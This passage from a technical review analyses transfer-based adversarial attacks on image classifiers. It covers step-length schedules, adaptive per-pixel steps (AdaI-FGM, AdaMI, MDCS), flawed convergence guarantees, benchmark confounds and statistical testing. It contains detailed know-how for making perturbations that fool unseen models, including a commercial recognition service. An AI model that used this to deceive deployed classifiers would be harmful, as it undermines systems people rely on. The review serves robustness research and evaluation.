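Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried the opposite, starting with short steps and making them longer. An ordinary attack would then put most of its budget on the late gradients, which they consider the least transferable. They avoid this by updating two images in parallel. A decoy $x$ explores with ordinary sign steps, and a "dual example" $z$ follows the average of all the decoy's gradients so far:

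$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha_t\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t + \alpha_t\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{j=0}^{t} g_j\Big), \qquad g_t=\nabla_x J(x_t,y).$$

The attacker submits $z$, although the attack computes no gradient at $z$ after the start. After five of ten iterations, the decoy has moved at most 4.4 levels with linearly increasing steps, compared with 8 levels with constant steps. More of the gradients therefore come from near the original image, and the long late steps of $z$ use them.

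This is close to momentum. An average has the same signs as a sum, so $z$ moves as it would in MI-FGSM with $\mu=1$ and no normalisation, except that the gradients are taken along the path of I-FGSM rather than that of $z$.

The combination raised I-FGSM's average success rate by 19.4 points to 92.5%, an average that apparently includes the surrogates. The gains were at least 5.5 points for MI-FGSM and 6.7 for NI-FGSM. With six networks together as the surrogate, the average success rate on defended models rose by 38.9 points for I-FGSM and 20.3 for MI-FGSM.

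The logarithmic sequence, which was the closest to constant steps, did best, and the exponential one did worst. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also compared logarithms with different bases and found little difference. If they normalised these sequences too, the base should have no effect, because changing it multiplies every step by the same factor, which cancels when the steps are divided by their sum.

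The 2024 experiments help separate the effect of the dual example from that of the schedule. They use a version in which the exploring image starts from random noise and is itself called the "dual example". For I-FGSM, adding this image with constant steps raised the success rate from 36.1% to 48.9%. Increasing the steps logarithmically raised it to 50.6%, so almost all of the gain came from the exploring image. Linear and exponential increases lowered the rate to 40.9% and 39.3%.

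By contrast, the second image alone raised MI-FGSM only from 55.6% to 56.1%, perhaps because momentum already averages gradients. Exponentially increasing steps brought it to 61.5%. The final step in that schedule covers 10 of the 16 levels, so the signs of the finished perturbation depend on gradients gathered over the whole run.

With several exploring images from different random starts, I-FGSM reached about 62% and MI-FGSM about 66%. The choice of schedule changed either figure by less than 1.5 points. This version requires more computation than the attacks it improves on because gradients must be computed for each extra image.

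### A separate step length for each pixel

A schedule shortens every pixel's step at the same time, but pixels don't all reach their best values together. The sign step already multiplies each pixel's gradient by a separate factor, $\alpha/|g_i|$, but that factor depends only on the current gradient, so it doesn't tend to shrink over the run.

Suppose the surrogate's loss near a pixel's best value is $-\tfrac12 k u^2$, where $u$ is the signed distance from that value. The gradient is $-ku$, so a gradient step with multiplier $\eta$ changes $u$ to $(1-\eta k)\,u$. The pixel gets closer to the peak only if $\eta < 2/k$. A sign step of length $\alpha$ is a gradient step with $\eta = \alpha/(k|u|)$, which exceeds $2/k$ when $|u|$ is less than $\alpha/2$. With steps of 1.6 levels, a pixel 0.3 levels from its best value jumps to 1.3 levels on the other side.

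Tao, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Step-size*, compare the sign step with AdaGrad, a method for training networks that divides each gradient entry by the accumulated size of its predecessors. For an attack, the AdaGrad update is

$$x_{t+1,i} = \mathrm{Clip}\left\{x_{t,i} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\sum_{j\le t} g_{j,i}^2}}\; g_{t,i}\right\}.$$

If the sum includes only the latest gradient, the update becomes the sign step. With the full sum, the denominator can't fall, so the multiplier can't rise. For instance, a pixel with successive gradients of 3, 0.1 and 0.1 moves by $\alpha$, then by about $0.03\alpha$ twice, whereas I-FGSM would move it by $\alpha$ each time.

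With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, this change (AdaI-FGM) raised I-FGSM's average on three ordinary victims from 19.1% to 40.9%, slightly above MI-FGSM's 40.0%. On three adversarially trained victims, AdaI-FGM averaged 8.0%, compared with 4.4% for I-FGSM and 11.0% for MI-FGSM.

The decaying multiplier may not explain all of AdaI-FGM's improvement over I-FGSM, because AdaI-FGM also took much longer steps at first. Its first step moves nearly every pixel by $\alpha$, which Tao, Bao and colleagues set to $2^{-4}$. That is about 16 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or 8 levels on the scale from $-1$ to 1 that many Inception networks use, compared with 1.6 levels for I-FGSM. Longer steps alone had already helped I-FGSM considerably in the patch-wise experiments on the same surrogate.

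Another variant divides the whole gradient by a single number, based on the average size of past gradients, rather than scaling each pixel separately. It still reached 37.5% on the ordinary victims, so most of the gain doesn't depend on adapting the steps pixel by pixel.

### AdaMI: scaling by accumulated momentum

*Adapting Step-size* left MI-FGSM's own update out of the adaptive scheme. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, bring it in. Their attack, AdaMI, keeps MI-FGSM's momentum $g$ but replaces the sign function with division by a running average of the squared momentum:

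$$v_{t+1,i} = \beta\,v_{t,i} + (1-\beta)\,g_{t+1,i}^2, \qquad x_{t+1,i} = \mathrm{Clip}\left\{x_{t,i} + \alpha_t\,\frac{g_{t+1,i}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1,i}+\delta}}\right\}.$$

The constant $\delta=10^{-20}$ only prevents division by zero. With $\beta=0$ and a constant $\alpha_t$, the attack is MI-FGSM. With a larger $\beta$, the step is short for a pixel whose momentum suddenly drops, because the average still contains the earlier, larger values.

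Tao, Long and colleagues used ResNet-34 as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255. AdaMI averaged 28.9% on seven victims, compared with 27.0% for MI-FGSM. A variant that scales by past gradients instead of past momentum averaged 27.0%, the same as MI-FGSM. Adding the adaptive scaling to neighbourhood conditional sampling, a much stronger attack, raised its average from 52.4% to 54.6%. Adding it to PGN, in a separate comparison on seven victims, gained only half a percentage point.

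These gains are small enough that step length could explain them. Because $v$ starts at zero, the first update divides the momentum by $\sqrt{1-\beta}$ times its own magnitude, so each pixel moves by $\alpha_1/\sqrt{1-\beta}$. At $\beta=0.9$, for example, that is 3.2 times MI-FGSM's step for the same $\alpha$. AdaMI's images also differed more from the originals than MI-FGSM's did. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images by a network's internal features, was 34.6, compared with 30.3 for MI-FGSM.

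### MDCS: forcing the multiplier to decrease

A running average can fall, in which case AdaMI's multiplier may rise again. Tao, Dai and colleagues rule this out in their 2026 attack by never letting a pixel's multiplier exceed its previous value. They call the rule MDCS, for monotonically decreasing coordinate-wise step sizes. Applied to MI-FGSM with momentum $m$, it is

$$d_{t,i} = \min\left(\frac{1}{|m_{t+1,i}|},\; d_{t-1,i}\right), \qquad d_{0,i}=1, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big\{x_t + \alpha_t\, d_t\odot m_{t+1}\big\}.$$

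Without the second term in the minimum, the product of $d$ and $m$ would be the sign of $m$, and the update would be an ordinary MI-FGSM step. Writing $R_{t,i}$ for the largest absolute momentum the pixel has had so far, we can express the distance it moves before clipping as

$$\alpha_t\,\frac{|m_{t+1,i}|}{\max(1,\;R_{t,i})}.$$

The rule forces the multiplier down, but doesn't necessarily shorten the distance a pixel moves. If a pixel's momentum keeps growing beyond 1, each value is a new record and the pixel moves by the full $\alpha_t$. It slows down only when its momentum falls below the record. With momentum values of 2, 3, 1 and $-1$ and a constant $\alpha$, MI-FGSM moves the pixel by $\alpha$, $\alpha$, $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$, while MDCS moves it by $\alpha$, $\alpha$, $\alpha/3$ and $-\alpha/3$. Here MDCS shortens the step before the sign changes, whereas GRA's decay indicator reacts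 only afterwards.

Because $d_{0,i}$ starts at 1, the scale of the momentum matters. The published algorithm divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute entries, as MI-FGSM's formula does, so no entry can exceed 1 and most are tiny. The cap $1/|m_i|$ is below 1 only if $|m_i|$ is greater than 1. That can't happen in the first iteration, and later it would require a single pixel value to repeatedly hold a large share of the entire gradient, so in practice $d$ would stay at 1.

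The attack would then take plain momentum steps of negligible size. Even with $\alpha = 6.4$ levels, the longest step searched, ten iterations would move the average pixel value by at most 0.0025 levels. Images changed this little could hardly fool a victim two thirds of the time, as MDCS images sometimes do. The experiments must have used a larger scale, most likely division by the mean absolute entry.

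With the mean, the average normalised entry is 1 and the rule has a real effect. In the first iteration, pixels with above-average gradients move by the full $\alpha$, and the others move in proportion to their gradients. Like the staircase and rescaling methods, MDCS therefore keeps some of the magnitude information that the sign function discards, which could contribute to its gains. AdaMI doesn't have this problem, because multiplying the momentum by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, apart from the tiny $\delta$.

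### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Tao, Dai and colleagues prove that MDCS with momentum approaches the maximum of the surrogate's loss at the rate

$$J(x^*) - J(\bar x_T) \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\right), \qquad \bar x_T = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t ,$$

where $x^*$ is the best permitted image. If the bound holds, four times as many iterations halve the guaranteed gap. The theorem assumes that the loss is concave over the permitted region, that the base step falls as $\alpha_t=\gamma/\sqrt t$, and that the weight on old momentum decays geometrically. It applies to the average of all the images along the path.

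The experiments don't follow most of this. The attack submits the last image instead of the average and uses a constant base step $\alpha=\epsilon\gamma/T$, with $\gamma$ tuned between 2 and 4. One term in the bound is proportional to $1/(\alpha T)$, which equals $1/(\epsilon\gamma)$ for this step length however large $T$ is, so more iterations can't bring the guaranteed gap to zero.

Concavity is also a strong assumption. Tao, Dai and colleagues justify it by noting that the region is small and that a successful example has a higher loss than the original image, but a function can rise without being concave, as $x^2$ does from 1 to 2. Assuming concavity rules out the poor local maxima that momentum is supposed to help the attack escape.

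Even if all the conditions held, ten iterations would be far too few for the bound to be useful. Let $M$ be the largest $L_1$ norm of the gradient in the permitted region. Two permitted images differ by at most $2\epsilon$ per pixel, so their losses can't differ by more than $2\epsilon M$. With $n$ pixel values and the most favourable constants, the proof's bound on the gap is at least $4\epsilon M\sqrt{n/T}$. This is tighter than the trivial limit of $2\epsilon M$ only when the number of iterations $T$ exceeds $4n$, which is about 600,000 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

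The theorem for AdaMI has similar conditions, and its rate depends on the sizes of the past momentum entries, with $1/\sqrt T$ as the worst case. Tao, Long and colleagues give a full proof only for a version without the adaptive scaling and sketch the extension. The sketch relies on the claim that the multiplier shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt t$ because the momentum is bounded, but an upper limit on the momentum doesn't stop the multiplier from growing when the momentum becomes small. The 2023 theorem for adaptive steps handles this by letting $\beta$ rise towards 1 during the run, whereas AdaMI keeps it fixed.

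All these results concern the surrogate's loss. In the 2023 experiments, an adaptive attack with a little momentum raised that loss faster than MI-FGSM did. But by Tao, Bao and colleagues' count, it won only 8 of the 16 comparisons on ordinarily trained models, and it did worse than MI-FGSM on every adversarially trained victim. They conclude that solving the surrogate's optimisation problem more accurately does not necessarily improve transfer.

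### Success rates with MDCS

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MDCS raised MI-FGSM's success rate on VGG-16 from 59.4% to 67.2%, but the rate on PiT-B, a vision transformer, rose only from 23.1% to 23.3%. Tao, Dai and colleagues also added MDCS to MEF, their name for neighbourhood conditional sampling, and to OPS, which averages gradients over many random transformations of the image. The table shows each attack's average results on six victims, without and with MDCS.

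| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | MEF | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.2% → 39.4% | 85.9% → 85.6% | 95.6% → 96.5% |
| VGG-16 | 47.5% → 49.0% | 68.9% → 71.2% | 88.8% → 90.0% |
| ViT-B | 52.1% → 56.7% | 82.2% → 83.3% | 94.2% → 96.4% |

The slight fall for MEF from ResNet-50 combines larger changes in both directions. Its success rate rose by one to three points on the three convolutional victims and on Visformer-S, but fell from 65.3% to 58.7% on ViT-B and from 81.1% to 78.8% on PiT-B. Tao, Dai and colleagues expect only moderate gains when an attack's momentum is already stable, as in OPS, but that wouldn't explain a loss of 6.6 points on ViT-B.

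MDCS also takes a longer base step than MI-FGSM in this comparison. At ten iterations, $\gamma$ between 2 and 4 gives steps of 3.2 to 6.4 levels, while MI-FGSM uses 1.6. When Tao, Dai and colleagues varied $\gamma$ from 0.25 to 10, the success rate of MDCS on Inception-v3 rose until about $\gamma=2$ and then levelled off at around 47%. They didn't test MI-FGSM with the same longer steps. Such steps added less than a point to MI-FGSM in the patch-wise experiments, which suggests that MDCS contributes something beyond step length, but those experiments used Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

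Tao, Dai and colleagues provide further evidence from models that match pictures with captions. They replaced the PGD update in three existing attacks with MDCS, using a budget of 8/255 and a reported step of 2/255 throughout. With the vision-transformer version of CLIP, an image-text model, as the surrogate, the strongest of the three attacks improved from 36.0% to 42.3% at disrupting caption retrieval on another model, ALBEF. If the reported step applies to both the PGD and MDCS versions of the attack, a longer base step shouldn't explain this gain. However, PGD has no momentum, so the replacement may have added momentum as well as the decreasing multiplier.

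## Measuring the effect of step length on image classifiers

Nearly all the success rates so far come from tests that each use about 1,000 ImageNet images, one surrogate, several victims, and the standard budget and step length. Sharing these settings makes results easier to compare, but each setting affects what the tests can detect.

### What the standard test hides

The choice of images matters because a victim also makes mistakes without any attack. If it misclassifies a share $e$ of the clean images, and the attack fools it on a share $s$ of the rest, the measured rate is roughly

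$$\mathrm{ASR} \approx e + (1-e)\,s .$$

With $e = 30\%$ and $s = 10\%$, the attack appears to succeed 37% of the time. Yang and colleagues avoided this inflation by selecting only images that every model gets right. But an image that even the weakest model gets right is probably easy, so the ASR on such images may understate the risk for ordinary photographs. The selection also changes whenever someone adds a victim model.

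In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark, TA-Bench, from 5,000 images that all ten of their models classify correctly. They report the victim models' accuracy instead of the ASR so that later researchers can add a victim without selecting new images.

They also found that many studies feed adversarial images directly into the victim model, although deployed classifiers usually resize and crop their inputs first. Resizing and cropping I-FGSM images made on ResNet-50 with a budget of 8/255 raised the victims' average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%, eliminating about an eighth of the attack's successes.

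Real attackers also have to save their images as files, which rounds pixel values to whole numbers. Wang and colleagues recommend saving images before testing them, because many studies evaluate unrounded values. Rounding affects short steps more than long ones. If a pixel starts at a whole number and takes 51 steps up and 49 down, at 0.16 levels each, it ends 0.32 levels away and rounding erases the change. After ten steps of 1.6 levels, the smallest non-zero change is 3.2 levels, which is large enough to survive rounding.

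### The 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues is the broadest comparison available. For the gradient-based attacks, they used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and measured success on it and twelve other models: three convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. The defences include an adversarially trained network (AT), randomised smoothing (RS), which classifies noisy copies of an image, and DiffPure, which cleans the image with a diffusion model.

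The table gives the published average over all 13 models, followed by averages for each group without the surrogate.

| Attack | All 13 models | Convolutional victims | Vision transformers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.3% | 45.2% | 16.0% | 28.9% |
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| NI-FGSM | 40.0% | 54.9% | 24.7% | 31.4% |
| DTA | 41.2% | 54.4% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
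| PI-FGSM | 44.7% | 64.0% | 19.8% | 42.2% |
| VMI-FGSM | 52.7% | 65.0% | 46.7% | 40.8% |
| EMI-FGSM | 54.7% | 76.9% | 44.4% | 40.6% |
| GRA | 67.9% | 83.3% | 63.0% | 56.6% |
| MEF | 77.5% | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% |

The ranking of the attacks depends on the victim models. The patch-wise attack PI-FGSM nearly matches VMI-FGSM on convolutional networks but does less than half as well on transformers, where even MI-FGSM beats it. The two attacks would therefore appear about equal in a study with only convolutional victims, like the undefended part of Yang and colleagues' test.

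The defence averages are harder to interpret. Every gradient-based attack scored between 39.7% and 49.7% on AT, even I-FGSM, which barely transfers to most other models. Much of the roughly 40% minimum is probably ordinary error on clean images, but the results table has no row for unattacked images to confirm this. Errors on clean images raise every attack's average and reduce the differences between attacks.

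DTA's results disagree with those of its inventors. Both studies used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same nominal settings, and they have three victim architectures in common:

| Victim | NI-FGSM, Yang and colleagues | DTA, Yang and colleagues | NI-FGSM, 2026 benchmark | DTA, 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 66.5% | 64.2% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 78.7% | 90.6% | 59.3% | 58.8% |
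| Inception-v3 | 55.8% | 72.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |

DTA's lead of 10 to 16 points almost disappears, and it falls slightly behind on two victim models. In the benchmark, DTA does better on the transformers, where it beats NI-FGSM by an average of 3.1 points, scoring 16.1% on ViT, 26.3% on PiT, 35.0% on Visformer and 33.6% on Swin. On the defences, it leads by only one point.

The image selection is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because keeping only easy images should have lowered Yang and colleagues' scores. The two studies may have used different pretrained weights. Wang and colleagues recommend recent weights for the ResNet family, which they note were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. The implementations may also differ, for example in how they scale the gradient before the look-ahead. Someone would have to run both versions of the code on the same models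 to find out.

DTA computes ten gradients per iteration but beats NI-FGSM by only 1.2 points on the 13-model average. IE-FGSM, which averages the gradient at the current image with the gradient at a point slightly further along, computes only two per iteration and scores 43.1%.

### Unfair comparisons

Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks do worse than VMI-FGSM, which dates from 2021. Their examples are AI-FGTM (36.3%) and AdaMSI-FGM (39.9%), which both adapt the step length during the run. They take this as a sign that earlier studies chose weak baselines. They found the same problem among attacks that transform the image. The inventors of some of these had compared them only with gradient-based attacks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, had already called existing evaluations unsystematic and sometimes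 unfair.

The 2026 benchmark also has a fairness problem, because it gives every untargeted attack ten iterations regardless of how much computation each iteration takes. VMI-FGSM computes about 20 times as many gradients as AI-FGTM or AdaMSI-FGM, so its higher score doesn't prove that adaptive steps are a bad idea. Wang and colleagues recommend that future studies report how much computation each attack uses, but their results tables don't include this.

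They also list faster convergence among the factors associated with better transfer, citing the papers on NI-FGSM, EMI-FGSM and AI-FGTM. The benchmark offers little support for this, because it measures success rates rather than how fast the loss rises, and AI-FGTM scored below MI-FGSM.

OPS averaged 91.2% across the 13 models at the benchmark's usual step length. MI-FGSM, the attack that such methods build on by default, averaged 38.3%. This 53-point gap is far larger than any difference that step length alone has produced in these experiments.

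### The 2024 sweeps

In *Bag of Tricks*, Zhang and colleagues tested how much the usual settings matter. They first varied the number of iterations from 1 to 20, using the same images and VGG-16 surrogate as in their schedule tests.

I-FGSM transferred less well with more iterations, and with ten it did worse than single-step FGSM. The other attacks improved at first. GIMI-FGSM peaked at five iterations and then declined, while VMI-FGSM improved throughout. An experimenter who fixes $T = 10$ therefore tests some attacks past their peak and others before it.

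Zhang and colleagues then multiplied the usual step $\epsilon/T$ by factors from 0.8 to 1.2. Several momentum attacks improved with longer steps, but PI-FGSM did worse when the steps were too long. Like the 2025 sweep on vision transformers, this one changes the size of the perturbation as well as the step length, since at a factor of 0.8 no pixel can change by more than 80% of the limit $\epsilon$.

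Their results at the default and best settings show how much tuning can matter:

| Attack | Default | Best | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.1% | 51.6% | 15.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 55.6% | 56.7% | 1.1 |
| NI-FGSM | 57.4% | 58.6% | 1.2 |
| PI-FGSM | 60.2% | 61.0% | 0.8 |
| GIMI-FGSM | 60.7% | 61.7% | 1.0 |
| EMI-FGSM | 65.0% | 67.1% | 2.1 |
| VMI-FGSM | 69.5% | 73.8% | 4.3 |

Momentum appears to add 19.5 points to I-FGSM at the default settings, but only 5.1 at the best settings. About three quarters of its apparent advantage therefore comes from running I-FGSM with unsuitable settings. A new method could beat default I-FGSM by 15 points without any new idea.

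Zhang and colleagues' tuned settings for attacking Google's image-recognition service are far from the defaults. I-FGSM takes only 2 steps, and MI-FGSM takes 5 with a decay factor of 1.2. VMI-FGSM takes 32 steps with 15 neighbours each. This requires about 500 gradients instead of the usual 200, so part of the attack's gain may come from extra computation. On 100 images, tuning raised the average success rate of five attacks on the service from 23.6% to 35.2%.

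*Bag of Tricks* doesn't describe a separate set of victim models for choosing the settings. An attacker who can't query the victim would have to choose the settings on other models and might gain less.

Equal settings don't guarantee a fair comparison either. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of attacks on commercial cloud services, limits its conclusions about the attacks to the hyperparameters it used. For example, it fixed one attack's confidence setting at zero because the other attacks didn't have one, although a higher value might have suited an attacker better.

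TA-Bench suggests that the form of momentum matters little once an attack varies its inputs enough. Li and colleagues combined each optimiser with added noise, random resizing, shifts and dropped patches of the perturbation, and ran every attack for 100 iterations with steps of 1/255. Averaged over ten surrogates, the victim models' accuracy was 42.46% with MI-FGSM, 42.45% with NI-FGSM and 42.42% with a variant that looks ahead along the previous gradient. Testing a change to the update rule on plain I-FGSM or MI-FGSM can therefore exaggerate how much that change would add to a strong attack.

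### Confounds and remedies

Several other quantities usually change along with the step length, or differ between the attacks under comparison.

| Confound | Effect on the comparison | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ and $T$ change together | Shorter steps come with more updates | Fix one while varying the other |
| Unequal gradient counts | More averaging can look like a better update rule | Give each attack the same total and plot ASR against it |
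| Unequal perturbation size | Reversals weaken the noise, and longer steps strengthen it | Report the size and compare rescaled perturbations |
| Few surrogate–victim pairs | The result may hold for only one family of networks | Use several families as surrogates and victims |
| Unequal tuning | A badly tuned baseline makes a new attack look better | Tune every attack on separate images and victims |

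The number of gradients averaged in each iteration matters even within a single method. Niu and colleagues varied this number for VMI-FGSM, GRA, PGN and GGS. Success rose substantially for all four up to about 15 gradients, and all but VMI-FGSM could still gain beyond that. The useful number depends on the attack. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which computes attacks through a diffusion-based denoiser, averaging five random passes worked much better than using one, but averaging ten added little.

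A fair test has to control how each attack uses its gradients as well as the total number it computes. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, for example, the totals were equal, but NI-FGSM used its extra gradients to take shorter steps. Suya and colleagues favour equal running time, which suits an attacker choosing a method but doesn't explain why one method is better.

The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of attack. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, I-FGSM scored 61.4% with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, while MI-FGSM scored 55.6% with VGG-16. The victim models were not identical, but the gap of 5.8 points is large. Changing the surrogate can also reverse the effect of a step-length schedule. The exponential schedule lowered PI-FGSM's score with VGG-16 as the surrogate but raised it by 0.6 points with ResNet-18.

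### Sampling error

With $N$ independently chosen images and a measured success rate $\hat p$, the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}} .$$

For a score of 70% on 1,000 images, this gives ±2.8 points. The interval narrows to ±0.9 points with 10,000 images and widens to ±9.0 with 100, the number used in the Google test. If two attacks each score around 70% on separate sets of 1,000 images, the interval for the difference between their scores is about ±4 points.

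Most studies run both attacks on the same images, which allows a sharper test. Images that both attacks fool, or that neither fools, say nothing about which is better. If $b$ images fool the victim only under attack A and $c$ only under attack B, the estimated difference is $(b-c)/N$, with a standard error of

$$\frac1N\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} .$$

Suppose A succeeds on 720 of 1,000 images and B on 700. If only A succeeds on $b=50$ images and only B on $c=30$, the difference is 2.0 ± 1.7 points, which is probably real. If $b=150$ and $c=130$, it is 2.0 ± 3.3 points and could easily be chance. The success rates are the same in both cases, so readers can't do this calculation unless researchers publish the result for each image.

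Averaging over victims reduces the error less than it would if their results were independent, because an image that fools one victim often fools others. For $M$ victims with similar success rates and an average correlation $\rho$ between their results, averaging multiplies the error by $\sqrt{(1+(M-1)\rho)/M}$. With five victims and $\rho = 0.4$, the interval narrows from ±2.8 points to ±2.0, compared with ±1.3 for independent results.

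None of these intervals includes the uncertainty from the choice of models. In the 2026 benchmark, DTA's lead over NI-FGSM ranges from −2.3 points on VGG-16 to +4.9 on Visformer. If the twelve victim models were a random sample of possible victims, the average lead would be 1.3 ± 1.4 points, so even its sign would be uncertain. They aren't a random sample, and all twelve results come from a single surrogate, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

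### Metrics beyond the success rate

The ASR counts only the images that cross the victim's decision boundary. Two attacks can have the same ASR even though one raises the victim's loss much further on the images that don't cross. Recording the loss would reveal smaller effects of step length, especially on hard victims, where few images cross the boundary.

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between perturbation size and attack success rate (ASR). They attacked classifiers on four medical image datasets, using seven attacks and budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, for 3,500 combinations in all. Among vision transformers, the correlation between the ASR and the perturbation's Euclidean length was 0.01. Two measures of image quality, PSNR and SSIM, correlated just as weakly with the ASR, although they correlated strongly with the perturbation's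 length.

This doesn't show that size is irrelevant to transfer. Curl and colleagues applied ImageNet-trained networks to medical images without further training and counted every misclassified image as a success. A network that has never learned the medical classes would get most images wrong without any attack. That would explain why all six single-surrogate attacks, from FGSM to VMI-FGSM, scored between 80.5% and 81.4% on unseen models. In the standard ImageNet setting, Dong and colleagues found that attack success on a victim model rose roughly in line with the budget.

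### A test that varies each quantity separately

The direct test proposed for telling oscillation from fitting would vary only the step length. A fuller version would cross three quantities, clipping the image after each update:

- step lengths of 0.16, 0.4, 1.6, 4 and 16 pixel levels;
- 10 or 100 iterations;
- 1 or 10 gradients per iteration, with the ten sampled within 1.6 levels of the current image.

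This gives 20 combinations and 6,050 gradients per image, about as many as three runs of VDTA. Running I-FGSM and MI-FGSM on four surrogates with 1,000 images would require about 48 million gradients. That would take roughly 14 hours at the speed Niu and colleagues reported for GGS on ResNet-50, and longer on larger surrogates.

With 100 iterations and one gradient per iteration, even the shortest step can move a pixel to the edge of the perturbation budget, so comparing the five step lengths separates the effect of step length $\alpha$ from that of the number of iterations $T$. Raising $T$ from 10 to 100 at a fixed step of 1.6 measures the effect of extra iterations. Ten iterations with ten gradients each use as many gradients as 100 iterations with one, so comparing these two settings shows whether an attack gains more from averaging gradients or from taking more steps.

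For each run, the experimenter should record the share of pixels whose update changes sign between iterations, and how much of the surrogate's gradient those pixels hold. The second figure separates reversals at important pixels from noise at unimportant ones. The size of the finished perturbation and the fraction of the movement that survives are

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \frac{\|x_T-x_0\|_2}{\sqrt d}, \qquad E = \frac{\|x_T-x_0\|_1}{\sum_t\|x_{t+1}-x_t\|_1},$$

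where $d$ is the number of pixel values. A pixel that takes seven steps forward and three back, without clipping, has an $E$ of 0.4.

The log should also include both models' losses and the cosine between their gradients at each iteration. The experimenter can compute the victim's gradient as long as the attack never uses it. For sign steps, the log should also include the share of the victim gradient's total absolute value that lies in coordinates where the two models' gradients have the same sign.

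Each perturbation would be tested on the victim models twice, once as the attack produced it and once rescaled to a common RMS within the budget. If rescaling closes the gap in transfer between short and long steps, perturbation size explains the gap. If short steps still transfer worse, the loss and alignment records can help determine whether the cause is oscillation or fitting to the surrogate.

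The victim models should include convolutional networks, transformers and adversarially trained models, with the error on clean images reported separately for each. Uncertainty should be estimated by resampling both the images and the models, because testing 1,000 images on one pair of networks gives only one observation of how step length affects transfer between networks.
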